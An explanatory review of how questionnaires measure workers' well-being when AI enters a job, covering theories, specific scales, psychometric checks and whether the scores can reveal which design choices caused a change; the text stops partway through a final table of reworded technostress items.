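# Measuring workers' well-being when AI is used at work, and whether the measures point to design choices

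## What well-being at work means and how questionnaires measure it

Well-being at work means how satisfied, tired, anxious or absorbed a person's job makes them, and whether the work means anything to them. Psychologists and occupational health researchers have studied it for decades, mostly with questionnaires. Many now use the same questionnaires to study what happens when employers bring artificial intelligence (AI) into a job. The AI might draft a lawyer's letters, rank patients for a nurse, or send a warehouse worker to the next shelf.

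A well-being score alone is of limited use to an employer. If a survey finds staff more exhausted a year after a new AI system arrived, someone has to decide whether to change the tasks the system does, who may overrule it, what it monitors or the pace it sets. A 2026 working paper argues that existing scales record workers' outcomes and leave out these choices. Judging whether that is true of a particular scale requires knowing what the scale contains, which theory it is based on and how good the evidence for it is.

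### From a design decision to a well-being outcome

Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, judge a technology by how it affects people's tasks, because much research already connects the features of a job to how workers fare. Their reasoning can be extended to a chain of four steps. An employer or developer makes a **design decision** about how AI enters the job. The decision alters **work characteristics**, which are features of the job such as autonomy, workload, variety and feedback. The worker then **experiences** the altered job as, for example, rushed, dull or absorbing. Over weeks or months, that experience contributes to a **well-being outcome** such as strain, burnout or satisfaction.

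Suppose agents at a call centre type up their notes after each call and press a button when they are ready for the next one. Some use the gap to drink some water or to calm down after an angry caller. Management then buys a tool that matches callers to agents and connects the next call as soon as the last one ends. Removing the button also removes the pause, although nobody intended that.

| Link | In the call centre | What could record it |
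|---|---|---|
| Design decision | The tool connects the next call at once; agents have no "ready" button | The tool's settings, or a question to the person who configured it |
| Work characteristic | Agents have less say over timing, and the pace rises | An item such as "I can decide the pace of my work" |
| Experience | Agents feel rushed, or feel that they have no choice | An item such as "At work I feel pushed" |
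| Well-being outcome | Exhaustion, lower satisfaction | An item such as "I am worn out by the end of a shift" |

Parker and Grote distinguish timing autonomy (choosing when to do a task) from method autonomy (choosing how) and decision-making autonomy (influence over wider decisions). The agent has lost timing autonomy but may have kept the other two, so a questionnaire that covers only method autonomy would not detect the change.

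The same software can have different effects in different workplaces. A manager could set the tool to wait thirty seconds between calls, or restore the button. Parker and Grote stress that the effects of technology on jobs are not deterministic, and cite a 1990 study of advanced manufacturing machines by Wall and colleagues. Operators' well-being and the system's performance were both higher where operators had the authority to deal with problems themselves than where they only monitored the machines and specialists handled the faults. The advantage was largest in systems where a lot varied from day to day.

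Reasoning backwards from a score to its cause is harder. If agents report less control over their pace this year than last, the cause may be the tool, a staffing cut in the same month, or a new supervisor who dislikes idle agents, and the score would look the same in all three cases.

### Three theories behind the scales

Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model in the late 1970s. Demands are the pace and amount of work and the conflicts between a worker's roles. *The Cross-Sectional Association of Scales from the Job Content Questionnaire 2* divides control, also called decision latitude, into skill discretion, which is how the job uses and develops a worker's abilities, and decision authority, which is how far workers can influence their work. *Job Characteristics, Well-Being and Physical Activity* quotes Karasek's own definition of control as "the discretion permitted the worker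 in deciding how to meet these demands". Dividing both dimensions into high and low gives four kinds of job. Karasek expected the most harm to health in jobs with high demands and low control, a combination that researchers call job strain. The new tool moves the call-centre agent towards job strain by raising demands and reducing control.

A Norwegian index, described in *Constructing and validating an occupational job strain index*, has six items on control: deciding how to do the work, deciding its pace, making important decisions, using skills, developing skills, and monotony. The lost pause directly affects one of the six. If an agent's answers to the other five stayed the same, her control score would drop only slightly, even though the change might matter a great deal to her. Researchers also differ in how they use such items to classify work as "high strain". *Chronic Occupational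 Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* reports on a systematic review of 496 observational studies within the demand-control framework, which found wide differences in how the studies defined and measured high strain.

The job demands-resources model covers a broader range of job features. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) defines demands as aspects of a job that require sustained effort and therefore take a physical or psychological toll. Resources are aspects that help people reach their goals, soften the impact of demands, or stimulate learning. Heavy demands require extra effort, which drains workers and may lead to exhaustion and ill health. Resources satisfy psychological needs, which increases engagement and in turn improves performance. Resources such as feedback or variety can also reduce the strain that demands cause. The evidence includes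 a meta-analysis by Lesener and colleagues of 57 samples of workers followed over time, with 37,324 people in total. It found that demands predicted later burnout, while resources most strongly predicted later engagement.

Karasek used two fixed dimensions, whereas a researcher using the job demands-resources model can include almost any feature of a job. This makes the model easy to apply to AI, since "having to check the tool's output" can simply be added as a demand. But two studies may both test the model with hardly any items in common. In its basic form, the model also starts with the demands and resources themselves and leaves out the employer's decision that produced them.

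Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation founded by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, proposes three basic psychological needs: autonomy (a feeling of volition), competence (a feeling of mastery) and relatedness (a feeling of connection). In *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026) explain how satisfying these needs encourages autonomous motivation, in which people work because they enjoy a task or see its point. People with controlled motivation work for a reward, to avoid punishment, or to protect their self-esteem. Meta-analyses find that people whose needs are satisfied at work perform better and feel better, and that working mainly for rewards or to avoid punishment goes with worse well-being and makes almost no difference to performance. According to this theory, the effect of the call-centre tool depends on whether agents still feel that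 they are acting willingly, rather than on whether they have a button.

### Autonomy in the job and autonomy as a feeling

In this literature, "autonomy" therefore means a feature of the work in the first two theories and a feeling in self-determination theory. *Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work* (Van den Broeck, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2010) points out that a worker can have one without the other, since an employee who follows a supervisor's request is not acting independently but may act quite willingly if the supervisor has given a good reason. An agent on an emergency line might accept back-to-back calls for such a reason. An agent with complete freedom over timing, however, might feel no freedom because her pay depends on the number of calls she takes.

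Questionnaires have often mixed need satisfaction with its causes and effects. Van den Broeck and colleagues found both in the scales then used to measure need satisfaction at work. "People at work tell me I am good at what I do" describes support from colleagues, which is a feature of the workplace. "How much do you enjoy your work" describes a likely result of satisfied needs. When a scale includes such items, part of the correlation between job features and "need satisfaction" comes from measuring job features twice.

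The researchers built a new scale to measure the needs alone, using four samples and 1,185 people, among them 261 Dutch call-centre agents. In one sample, they measured task autonomy separately, with items such as "I can decide for my own which task I execute", to test how it relates to felt autonomy. A study of AI that reports a fall in "autonomy" is hard to interpret unless readers know which kind of item it used. The remedies also differ, since a loss of job autonomy calls for a change to the tool or its rules, whereas a better explanation might restore felt autonomy.

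### Pleasure and meaning

Outcomes divide similarly into hedonic well-being, which is pleasure and satisfaction, and eudaimonic well-being, which is growth, purpose and functioning well. *Understanding well-being at work* (Bartels, Peterson and Reina, 2019) cites research on life in general in which the two correlate strongly, at 0.70, yet almost half of people are high on one but not the other. It also cites experiments by Nix and colleagues in which people who succeeded at an activity, but had little choice in how to do it, reported high hedonic and low eudaimonic well-being. A worker could be in a similar position if her AI tool produces good results in a way she did not choose.

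Researchers usually treat job satisfaction as the hedonic measure of well-being at work. Work engagement, a state of vigour, dedication and absorption, serves as a eudaimonic measure. Bakker and colleagues distinguish the two by energy, since satisfaction can be calm or even sated, while engagement involves enthusiasm and high activation. A survey that measures only job satisfaction could therefore miss a loss of enthusiasm among contented staff.

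Researchers also place the same measure at different points in the chain, depending on their model. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 360 employees in three waves and treated meaningfulness and engagement as steps between AI use and feelings such as enthusiasm and anxiety. Other researchers treat engagement as the end point.

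### How researchers build a scale

Engagement and autonomy are constructs, which means they can't be observed directly. A scale is a set of questionnaire items whose combined answers are meant to measure a construct. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the standard procedure for creating a scale into nine steps, and the eudaimonic scale of Bartels and colleagues illustrates most of them.

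Developing a scale begins with a definition and a pool of candidate items, which should be at least twice as long as the final scale. Items come from theory and existing scales, and ideally also from interviews with the people the scale is for. Boateng and colleagues recommend five response points for answers that run from none to a lot, and seven for answers that run between opposites, such as dissatisfied to satisfied. Bartels and colleagues began with 36 items, of which 25 covered a person's own energy, purpose and growth, and 11 covered relations with others at work.

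Next, typically five to seven experts rate whether each item fits the definition and whether the set covers all of it, which is **content validity**. Members of the target group then talk through how they understand the questions. No later statistic can reveal an item that nobody wrote, so a gap at this stage is permanent. If the definition of control leaves out timing, the scale will miss the lost pause even if every other step goes well. Bartels and colleagues had 44 acquaintances of academic colleagues rate how well the items fitted the definitions. These ratings are weaker evidence of coverage than an expert panel's would have been.

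Factor analysis comes next. Researchers give the items to a sample, commonly 200 to 300 people or ten people per item, and look at which answers rise and fall together. If items about colleagues form one group and items about purpose form another, two factors probably lie behind the answers. An item's loading is the strength of its relationship to a factor, and researchers often drop items that load below 0.40. Bartels and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the answers of 120 MBA students, removing any item that loaded below 0.70 on its own factor or above 0.30 on the other. Eight items remained, four per factor.

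The structure then has to hold up in new data. In a confirmatory factor analysis researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations they observe. Two fit indices appear in almost every validation paper:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) expresses how much better the proposed structure fits than a baseline model. Higher is better, and 0.95 is a common threshold.
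- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit that remains, adjusted for the complexity of the model. Lower is better: 0.06 or less is good, and above 0.10 is poor.

Good fit is evidence only about how the items group together, so researchers use other tests of validity to check whether they have named a group correctly.

**Convergent validity** means that a scale correlates with measures of similar things. **Discriminant validity** means that its correlations with measures of different constructs are low enough to tell them apart. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the correlation between burnout and depression at 0.80, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The scale of Bartels and colleagues narrowly passed their test of discriminant validity, which required its two halves to correlate with each other more strongly than the scale did with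 neighbouring constructs. The halves correlated at 0.50, and the scale correlated with employee engagement at 0.49.

**Predictive validity** means that scores predict something that happens later. Over two weeks the scale predicted employees' intention to quit and their ratings of their own creativity, but not their absences. The authors suggest that two weeks may be too short for absences to show a pattern. That is reasonable, but it leaves the scale supported only by other self-reports. Van den Broeck and colleagues tested their scale more stringently by checking it against who actually left the organisation over six months.

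Boateng and colleagues also list a comparison of "known groups", in which researchers check whether scores differ between two groups that ought to differ. For AI at work, researchers could compare two similar call centres, one with the ready button and one without. If scores on a job control scale do not differ between the two, the scale is of little help in deciding whether to include the button.

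Comparisons of that kind rest on **measurement invariance**, which is evidence that a scale works the same way in different groups or at different times. Researchers check first that the items form the same factors in each group, then that the loadings match, then that people with the same underlying level give the same answers. It is safe to compare averages only after all three checks. A change in the job can affect how people understand a question. "I can decide the pace of my work" may make a worker think of how fast she writes before an AI tool arrives, and of how fast she approves drafts afterwards. The average could shift because the question's meaning has changed. Researchers have tested invariance over time for some of the older instruments. *Factor Structure and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Demand Control Support Model*, for instance, concerns a 17-item Swedish questionnaire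 on demands, control and support at work.

### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot establish

The number that papers report most often is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. It shows how consistently people answer the items of one scale. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives the standardised version:

α = (k × r̄) / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. For four items with an average correlation of 0.5:

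α = (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.80

Researchers commonly accept a reliability of 0.70 and prefer 0.80 or more. The formula includes the number of items, so a longer scale scores higher even when its items are no better. Eight items with the same average correlation of 0.5 give 0.89.

Adding items can even hide that a scale covers several unrelated things. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* recounts a demonstration by Cortina, in which a scale covers three independent topics. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.30, and items on different topics do not correlate. With six items, two per topic, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.06 and alpha is 0.28. With eighteen items, six per topic, alpha reaches 0.64. If the correlation within each topic is 0.50 instead, the formula gives an alpha of 0.76 for the eighteen items, which most journals would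 accept.

This happens in real data as well. The eight items of Bartels and colleagues had an overall alpha between 0.87 and 0.90, which looks like excellent evidence of a single construct. But a one-factor model had a CFI of only 0.68 to 0.82, far below the threshold, while a two-factor model reached 0.96 to 0.99. Tavakol and Dennick explain in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure one thing.

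Repetitive questions also inflate alpha. Alkhadim gives the example of "fear of upsetting important others" and "fear of upsetting parents". Parents are important others, so the two answers agree partly because the questions overlap. Asking nearly the same question four times can produce a high alpha, but the scale will then cover less of the construct than a more varied set of questions with a lower alpha.

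Even a varied set of items that all load on a single factor can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company surveys its call-center agents on "autonomy with AI" with the items "The tool gives me useful options", "The tool fits the way I work", "I am comfortable using the tool" and "The tool helps me do my job". The answers would probably correlate strongly, but they would measure whether agents like the tool rather than their autonomy. An agent who likes it very much may still have lost all control over when the next call comes.

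### Placing a measure on the chain

The Norwegian items on control concern work characteristics, the scale of Van den Broeck and colleagues concerns experience, and scales of burnout and job satisfaction concern outcomes. These categories overlap. A worker's description of her own job partly reflects her experience of it, and an exhausted worker may rate her control lower than a rested colleague in the same job would. Answers from a single questionnaire can also correlate just because one person gave them all in one sitting.

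The design decision is the hardest thing to find in these instruments. Zhang and colleagues define AI usage as the extent to which employees integrate AI into their tasks. Under this definition, two agents who use the same tool all day have the same AI usage, even if only one of them can pause the calls. To connect the pause with the exhaustion, a study would need a record of how the tool was set up, workers whose set-ups differ but whose jobs are otherwise alike, and measures of the job and the outcome that are sensitive enough to detect the difference. For each scale or study in this field, one therefore has to ask whether it measures the design decision, the job or the worker's well-being, and what, if anything, connects the decision to well-being.

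## General work and health questionnaires used in studies of AI

Most questionnaires that researchers use to study AI at work are older than the technology. Their designers wanted nurses, welders and clerks to answer the same questions, so the items describe jobs and feelings in general terms and rarely mention machines or programs. The Job Diagnostic Survey, the Copenhagen questionnaire and the SMART model mainly measure work characteristics. The WHO-5, the PHQ-4, the stress items of the DASS-21 and burnout scales measure outcomes. A long questionnaire from a US government institute covers both.

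### The Job Diagnostic Survey

In *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, Hackman and Oldham (1974) present a questionnaire to help employers find jobs that need redesigning and then measure how the redesign affects the people in them. They also meant it for measuring the effects of "naturally-occurring modifications of technology or work systems".

The Job Diagnostic Survey measures five core characteristics of a job. Skill variety is the range of activities and skills the job needs, task identity is whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, and task significance is the work's effect on other people. Autonomy is the worker's discretion over scheduling and procedures, and feedback is what the worker can tell from the work itself about how well it is going. Workers answer three items on each characteristic, using a seven-point scale. Agreeing with the item "The job is quite simple and repetitive"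 lowers the score for skill variety. The full survey also covers satisfaction and motivation, but according to Paul Spector's *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, most people who use it choose only the 15 items on the five characteristics.

Hackman and Oldham combine the five into a motivating potential score (MPS):

MPS = ((skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3) × autonomy × feedback

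The score can range from 1 to 343. Suppose a repair technician who plans her own visits rates variety at 5, identity at 4, significance at 6, autonomy at 6 and feedback at 5. The first three average 5, so her score is 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. Her employer then introduces an AI scheduler that fixes the order and time of every visit. If her autonomy rating drops to 3 and nothing else changes, her score falls to 5 × 3 × 5 = 75.

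The divisor is 3 because the first term is an average of three ratings. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) prints it as 2, which would raise the technician's first score to 225. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's results fit a divisor of 3. In one condition, participants' average ratings were 3.51, 3.39 and 3.62 for the first three characteristics, 3.76 for autonomy and 3.47 for feedback. The reported score is 46.03, and these ratings give about 46 with a divisor of 3 and about 69 with a divisor of 2.

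In Ghosh and colleagues' study, fifty people watched videos of a team meeting with an AI assistant that was either competent or not, and that either waited to be asked or interrupted. Among the half who answered the survey as the team leader, the average MPS fell from 50 when the competent assistant waited to 22 when it interrupted, and the autonomy rating fell from 3.71 to 2.44. Because the researchers controlled the assistant's behaviour, they could attribute the drop to it. However, the participants were judging an imagined job after a short video, and it is unknown whether a real team leader would feel the same after a month.

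### Why multiplying the parts is doubtful

The formula gives autonomy and feedback far more weight than the other three characteristics. Halving the technician's autonomy lowers her score from 150 to 75, while halving her skill variety, which could happen if an AI system took over diagnosing faults, lowers it only to 125. An employer who relied on the MPS would conclude that the scheduler was three times as harmful as the diagnostic system.

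Little evidence supports that weighting. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) found no stated rationale for the calculation in the literature. It cites a meta-analysis of nearly 200 studies by Fried and Ferris, in which adding the five ratings predicted work outcomes better than multiplying them. A study of 1,193 blue-collar workers in Ontario also favoured adding. A study of 94 nursing employees favoured multiplying, because it made differences in how people respond to their jobs easier to detect, but that study is small and addresses a narrower question. When the ratings are added, the technician's score falls from 26 to 23, a drop of 12% rather than 50%, though neither percentage measures how much worse off she is.

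Reporting the five ratings separately avoids the problem, provided that workers distinguish them. Boonzaier and colleagues describe an analysis of 5,945 workers in which the expected five factors appeared in only two of 20 subsamples. In another analysis, of 6,930 employees, skill variety, task significance and autonomy merged into one factor. This matters for AI because a system that takes over the interesting tasks calls for a different remedy from one that sets the schedule, and a merged factor cannot distinguish the two. Idaszak and Drasgow traced part of the poor fit to the negatively worded items and rewrote them in 1987. The revised version fits the five factors better, although in a sample of 224 dairy workers it predicted satisfaction and productivity no better than the original.

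An unusual strength of the Job Diagnostic Survey is its parallel form for people who do not hold the job. Hackman and Oldham compared the ratings of employees, their supervisors and researchers who had watched the job for an hour or two. On autonomy, employees' ratings correlated at 0.58 with supervisors' and 0.76 with researchers'. On feedback from the job, the correlation with supervisors was only 0.33. Based on these figures, which cover only 12 to 21 jobs, Hackman and Oldham recommended using at least two sources of ratings. Boonzaier and colleagues are more willing to rely on workers alone, because experiments show that when researchers change a job, workers' ratings move in the same direction.

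For a study of AI, the larger gap is that none of the five characteristics covers workload or pace. If the call-centre tool described earlier made agents work faster, their ratings on all five could stay the same. The definition of autonomy also combines control over scheduling with control over procedures, so an agent who has lost the first but kept the second may give a middling rating.

### The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire

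The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) covers demands as well as resources. Danish researchers created it for studies of work and health and for employers' risk assessments, and an international network now maintains it. *The Third Version of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire* (Burr, Berthelsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a middle version with 60 items on 26 dimensions and a long version with 148 items on 45. Researchers convert the answers to a score from 0 to 100 for each dimension. A higher score means more of whatever the dimension is named after, so a high score is bad for "work pace" but good for "influence at work".

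Several items cover something close to what happened in the call centre. "Do you have to work very fast?" would pick up the rise in pace. "Can you decide when to take a break?" might pick up the loss of the pause between calls, if agents think of half a minute as a break. The most direct item, on workers' influence over how quickly they work, is only in the long version, so an employer who chose the middle version to save time would miss it.

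Burr and colleagues tested the middle version on 23,361 employees in six countries, and most of its scales reached an alpha above 0.70. Alpha was 0.80 for influence at work and 0.69 for control over working time, the scale with the item on breaks, which they tested only in Spain and Turkey. That scale's items on taking holidays and on leaving work for half an hour fitted poorly in Turkey, perhaps because law or company policy decides these things there. On some scales, many respondents already had the highest possible score. On average across the countries, 25% did for the meaning of their work, so their scores could not rise if an AI tool made their jobs more meaningful.

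Later validation has tested more than alpha. *Psychometric validation of the Czech Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ III)* supports the structure and measurement invariance of both versions in a nationwide sample. It also proposes a screening version with one item per dimension. This version would be quick to fill in, but it could miss a change caused by the AI system if the dimension's single item didn't cover it.

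The network revised the questionnaire partly because of the digitalisation of work, and its additions included an item on cyberbullying. However, none of the 45 dimensions is about software that allocates, monitors or rates work. A low score on influence shows that workers have little say, but not whether a program, a manager or a customer makes the decisions.

### The SMART work design model

*The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts 16 work characteristics into five categories. The right-hand column of the table below adds an invented example of an AI design decision that could affect each category.

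| Category | Work characteristics | A design decision that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Task variety, skill variety, information processing, problem solving | The system diagnoses faults and staff carry out the repair |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job, feedback from others, role clarity | Cases pass to the system halfway, so staff never learn how they ended |
| Agency | Timing, method and decision-making autonomy | A scheduler fixes the order of visits |
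| Relational | Social support, task significance, contact with the people who benefit | A chatbot handles all routine customer contact |
| Tolerable demands | Low role overload, low role conflict, low work–home conflict | Staff must check every output within the old time limits |

Parker and Knight found the five categories in a sample of 1,107 workers and another of 709. In three waves of data from 573 people, each category predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through intermediate factors such as finding the work meaningful. These results come from workers' own reports, but in a further study of 108 employees, scores on some categories correlated with leaders' ratings of performance.

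Thrive at Work's *Personalised Feedback Report* (2026) compares a worker's scores on the model with benchmarks from over 3,000 Australian employees. A higher score is always better, even for tolerable demands, where it means that the demands are manageable. Anyone used to COPSOQ, where a high score on demands is bad, could easily mistake a good score for a bad one.

The report gives a score for each characteristic as well as each category, which can help identify what to change when AI affects a job. Suppose a call-centre agent rates all three kinds of autonomy at 4 out of 5, and a new tool cuts her timing autonomy to 1. Her average for agency falls from 4 to 3. A colleague who drops from 4 to 3 on each kind of autonomy also averages 3. Restoring the "ready" button might be enough for the first agent, while her colleague probably needs broader changes to the job.

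SMART therefore comes closer than the Job Diagnostic Survey to showing which part of a job needs attention. It still does not identify the cause, so the people who run a project have to supply that knowledge. Transformative Work Design's *SMART Work Design* describes a trial in Perth hospitals in which surgical teams met for five minutes before an operation to improve role clarity and feedback. The organisers had chosen this change themselves, so they knew which decision they were testing.

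### Short scales for mental health, stress and burnout

Outcome scales are shorter and easier to add to a survey. The table shows their standard form.

| Scale | Items and period | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | 5, last two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Each item 0–5; the sum times 4 gives 0–100, and higher is better |
| PHQ-4 | 4, last two weeks | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | Each item 0–3; total 0–12, and higher is worse |
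| DASS-21, stress subscale | 7, past week | "I found it hard to wind down" | Each item 0–3; researchers double the sum to give 0–42, and higher is worse |
| COPSOQ burnout scale (long version) | 4, last four weeks | "How often have you been emotionally exhausted?" | 0–100, and higher is worse |

The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has only positive statements, so it can detect a loss of energy or interest in people who are far from ill. The PHQ-4 has two items on depression and two on anxiety, and US researchers have included it in a survey on AI use. Clinicians use thresholds on both questionnaires to decide when to look further, such as a WHO-5 score of 50 or below. These thresholds were not designed for judging software. If a new tool lowered many workers' WHO-5 scores from 80 to 65, none of them would reach the threshold, but the employer would have good reason to investigate.

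These questionnaires also cover short periods, so a survey in the first two weeks after an AI system arrives measures the upheaval of the launch as well as the effects of the system. Workers may feel much better or worse three months later.

Chu and Chu (2026), in *When resilience backfires*, used the DASS-21 stress subscale in a survey of 482 managers in Chinese manufacturing. They changed the response scale to five points, from "never" to "very often", and dropped two of the seven items because of low loadings. The remaining items were internally consistent (alpha of about 0.90), but the scores are not comparable with those from the standard version. Their example item, "feeling anxious", also sounds more like the DASS-21's separate anxiety subscale than its stress subscale.

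Managers who reported more AI surveillance tended to report more distress three months later, with a correlation of 0.31. The stress items did not measure anything about AI. Surveillance was measured with a separate three-item scale, which included statements such as "AI-based technologies are used to track my work activities and progress". This scale measures whether managers feel tracked, but not what the system tracks, who sees the results or whether the results affect anyone's pay, which are the things an employer could change.

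Burnout scales differ in how closely they tie exhaustion to the job. The four COPSOQ items cover how often people feel worn out, tired, or physically or emotionally exhausted. A parent with a newborn could score high on all of them without any trouble at work. The Maslach Burnout Inventory, a longer and widely used measure, has items that mention work, such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work". It also covers detachment from the people one serves and a sense of accomplishment. This difference could be important in trials of AI note-taking tools for doctors, where burnout is an outcome, because a tool might reduce exhaustion by saving typing but not help a doctor who no longer cares about her patients. Even when an item mentions work, respondents must judge the cause themselves, and a tired doctor may not know whether her exhaustion comes from the notes, the night shifts or the waiting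 list. Burnout also overlaps closely with depression, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

### The NIOSH Worker Well-Being Questionnaire

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) designed the WellBQ to measure the whole of a worker's well-being, inside and outside the job, with one questionnaire. *Development of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health Worker Well-Being Questionnaire* (Chari, Sauter and colleagues, 2022) describes its 126 items, which cover the experience of work, workplace policies, the physical environment and safety, health, and life at home. The items form 16 scales, which researchers score by averaging, and 5 indices, which they score by counting "yes" answers. Another 31 items stand alone.

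Chari and colleagues started with 187 items, most of them from existing instruments, and cut the list after a pilot with 975 US workers in 2018. Alpha was above 0.80 for most scales and below 0.70 for only one. Some fit statistics were poor, however. The scale for positive feelings at work had an RMSEA of 0.22, more than twice the level that usually counts as poor. They attribute this partly to the small number of answer options, which can inflate the RMSEA. All the evidence for validity comes from correlations within this one survey.

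The WellBQ covers many topics, but some in little detail. It has only one item on job autonomy and one on work overload. A single autonomy item cannot distinguish between autonomy over timing, methods and decisions. Chari and colleagues class ratings of job autonomy as an "objective" measure because they describe conditions rather than feelings, but these ratings come only from workers. The WellBQ has no equivalent of the supervisor's form in the Job Diagnostic Survey.

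The questionnaire is especially useful for studying AI because it asks the same people about their jobs and their health, so researchers can measure how strongly the two are related. In the pilot, job autonomy correlated with job satisfaction at 0.44, with negative feelings at work at −0.21, and with a four-item scale of depression and anxiety that drew on the PHQ-4 at −0.11. Financial insecurity correlated with that scale at 0.40. Chari and colleagues note that correlations also weaken elsewhere in their data as outcomes become less directly related to the job.

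As a rough calculation, suppose an AI system lowers autonomy by one standard deviation, which is a large change, and the correlations are entirely causal. Job satisfaction would then fall by 0.44 standard deviations. To detect that with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 80 workers with the system and 80 without. Depression and anxiety would rise by only 0.11 standard deviations, which would take about 1,300 workers in each group to detect. A small trial that finds no change on the PHQ-4 is therefore weak evidence that the system has not made the job worse. Researchers studying a design decision do better to measure the work characteristic it should affect, and to add the health scale as a check for serious harm.

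### What comparison with other jobs and years can offer

General questionnaires allow comparisons, which partly makes up for their vagueness. An employer can compare staff's scores with their scores from before the AI system was introduced, or with those of other occupations. Oldham, Hackman and Stepina, in *Norms for the Job Diagnostic Survey*, provide averages from 6,930 employees in 876 jobs. *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III and Establishment of Benchmarks* provides similar benchmarks for Sweden, and every national version of COPSOQ shares a set of core items. The WellBQ had no norms when Chari and colleagues published it, and they warn that it has no firm thresholds for action.

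Scores can be compared across studies only if researchers don't change the questionnaire. Ghosh and colleagues used a five-point scale for the Job Diagnostic Survey, which lowers the highest possible Motivating Potential Score (MPS) from 343 to 125, and changed the number of items per characteristic. Chu and Chu altered the stress subscale. Such changes may suit a single study, but they remove the main reason to choose an old questionnaire over a new one written about AI.

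The comparison group must also be suitable. Average job insecurity on COPSOQ was 12 in the Swedish sample and 54 in the Spanish one. A multinational that introduced AI in Spain first and used its Swedish offices as the benchmark would find a large gap even if AI had no effect. Old norms pose a similar problem because jobs have changed in many ways since the 1970s.

Even a good benchmark cannot show what caused a change in scores. Suppose two branches of an insurance company both score 60 on COPSOQ's influence at work scale. One introduces an AI system that recommends which claims to pay, and a year later its score has fallen 12 points to 48. The other branch has fallen to 51 without any AI, because head office tightened its rules for everyone. The system can therefore account for about 3 of the 12 points at most, unless the branches also differed in some other way.

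Suppose the company also recorded how each team uses the system. At the first branch, staff in half of the teams may overrule a recommendation, and their average score is 54, compared with 42 for the other teams. The questionnaire is the same and still doesn't mention AI, but the scores now suggest that the right to overrule matters more than the presence of the system. How far to trust this depends on why only some teams have that right. If managers gave it to their most experienced staff, who already had more influence, the 12-point gap may have existed before the system was switched on.

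## Questionnaires reworded or written for AI at work

Researchers who want a questionnaire that mentions AI can reword one about an older technology or write new items. Most reworded questionnaires are based on scales of technostress, the stress people attribute to the technology they have to use. New scales more often cover what workers think of AI, and a few also cover the job in which it is used.

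### The technostress creators scale

Craig Brod described technostress in 1984 as a disease of adaptation to new computer technology. In 2008 Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues divided its sources into five "technostress creators", which are still the usual basis for questionnaires:

- Techno-overload: technology makes people work faster and longer.
- Techno-invasion: people feel that they must stay connected outside working hours.
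- Techno-complexity: people feel that their skills are inadequate and have to spend time learning.
- Techno-insecurity: people fear losing their job to the technology, or to someone who uses it better.
- Techno-uncertainty: constant changes and upgrades unsettle people.

The scale covers sources of stress, so a study that uses it needs another questionnaire to measure the outcome. Its items are also worded to attribute the pressure to the technology. If an employer raises targets because a chatbot drafts letters quickly, staff may report that technology makes them work faster, and their answers won't show that the target was raised.

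*Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (Lițan, 2025) applied the scale to AI with 217 Romanian adults, of whom 143 were employees and most of the others students or freelancers. Lițan acknowledges that the scale was not designed with AI in mind, but considers its five parts general enough to carry over. Each part was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.81 to 0.91. When Lițan modelled the five scores as reflecting a single factor, AI technostress, that factor accounted for about 65% of the variation in overload but only about 10% of the variation in uncertainty. Uncertainty had the highest alpha, yet it was the only part that did not correlate with anxiety or depression.

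One explanation is that people can agree that AI keeps changing without minding the changes. A programmer who enjoys trying each new model would score high on uncertainty but feel no stress. An employer who saw only a total score could not tell whether staff were overworked or had just noticed that the software changes often.

Separate scores for the five parts would help, but the parts are not always scored separately. In *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists*, Di Stefano, Salerno and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 radiology staff in Palermo and scored complexity and insecurity as a single factor. The combined score does not show whether someone needs training in difficult software or a clear answer about the future of her job.

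### Replacing "technology" with "ChatGPT"

In *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace*, Liu, Qu and Zhang (2026) print every item of their reworded scale, so readers can see what they changed. In October and November 2023 they surveyed 290 public school teachers in Taiwan, where the education ministry was promoting digital tools and schools were running workshops on ChatGPT. They took eight items from Khan and colleagues' 2023 study of e-learning in Malaysia and replaced "this technology", "technological" and "computer technology" with "ChatGPT".

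The table shortens the eight items and matches each to the closest of the five parts. The matching is an interpretation, since Liu and colleagues treat the items as one scale.

| Item, shortened | Closest part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know enough about ChatGPT to do a good job | Complexity | Kept |
| Needs a lot of time to learn and use it | Complexity | Kept |
| Lacks time to study it and improve | Complexity | Kept |
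| Finds that new recruits know more about it | Complexity or insecurity | Kept |
| Often finds it difficult to learn and apply | Complexity | Kept |
| Is constantly concerned about job security because of it | Insecurity | Kept |
| Must keep improving to avoid being replaced by it | Insecurity | Dropped |
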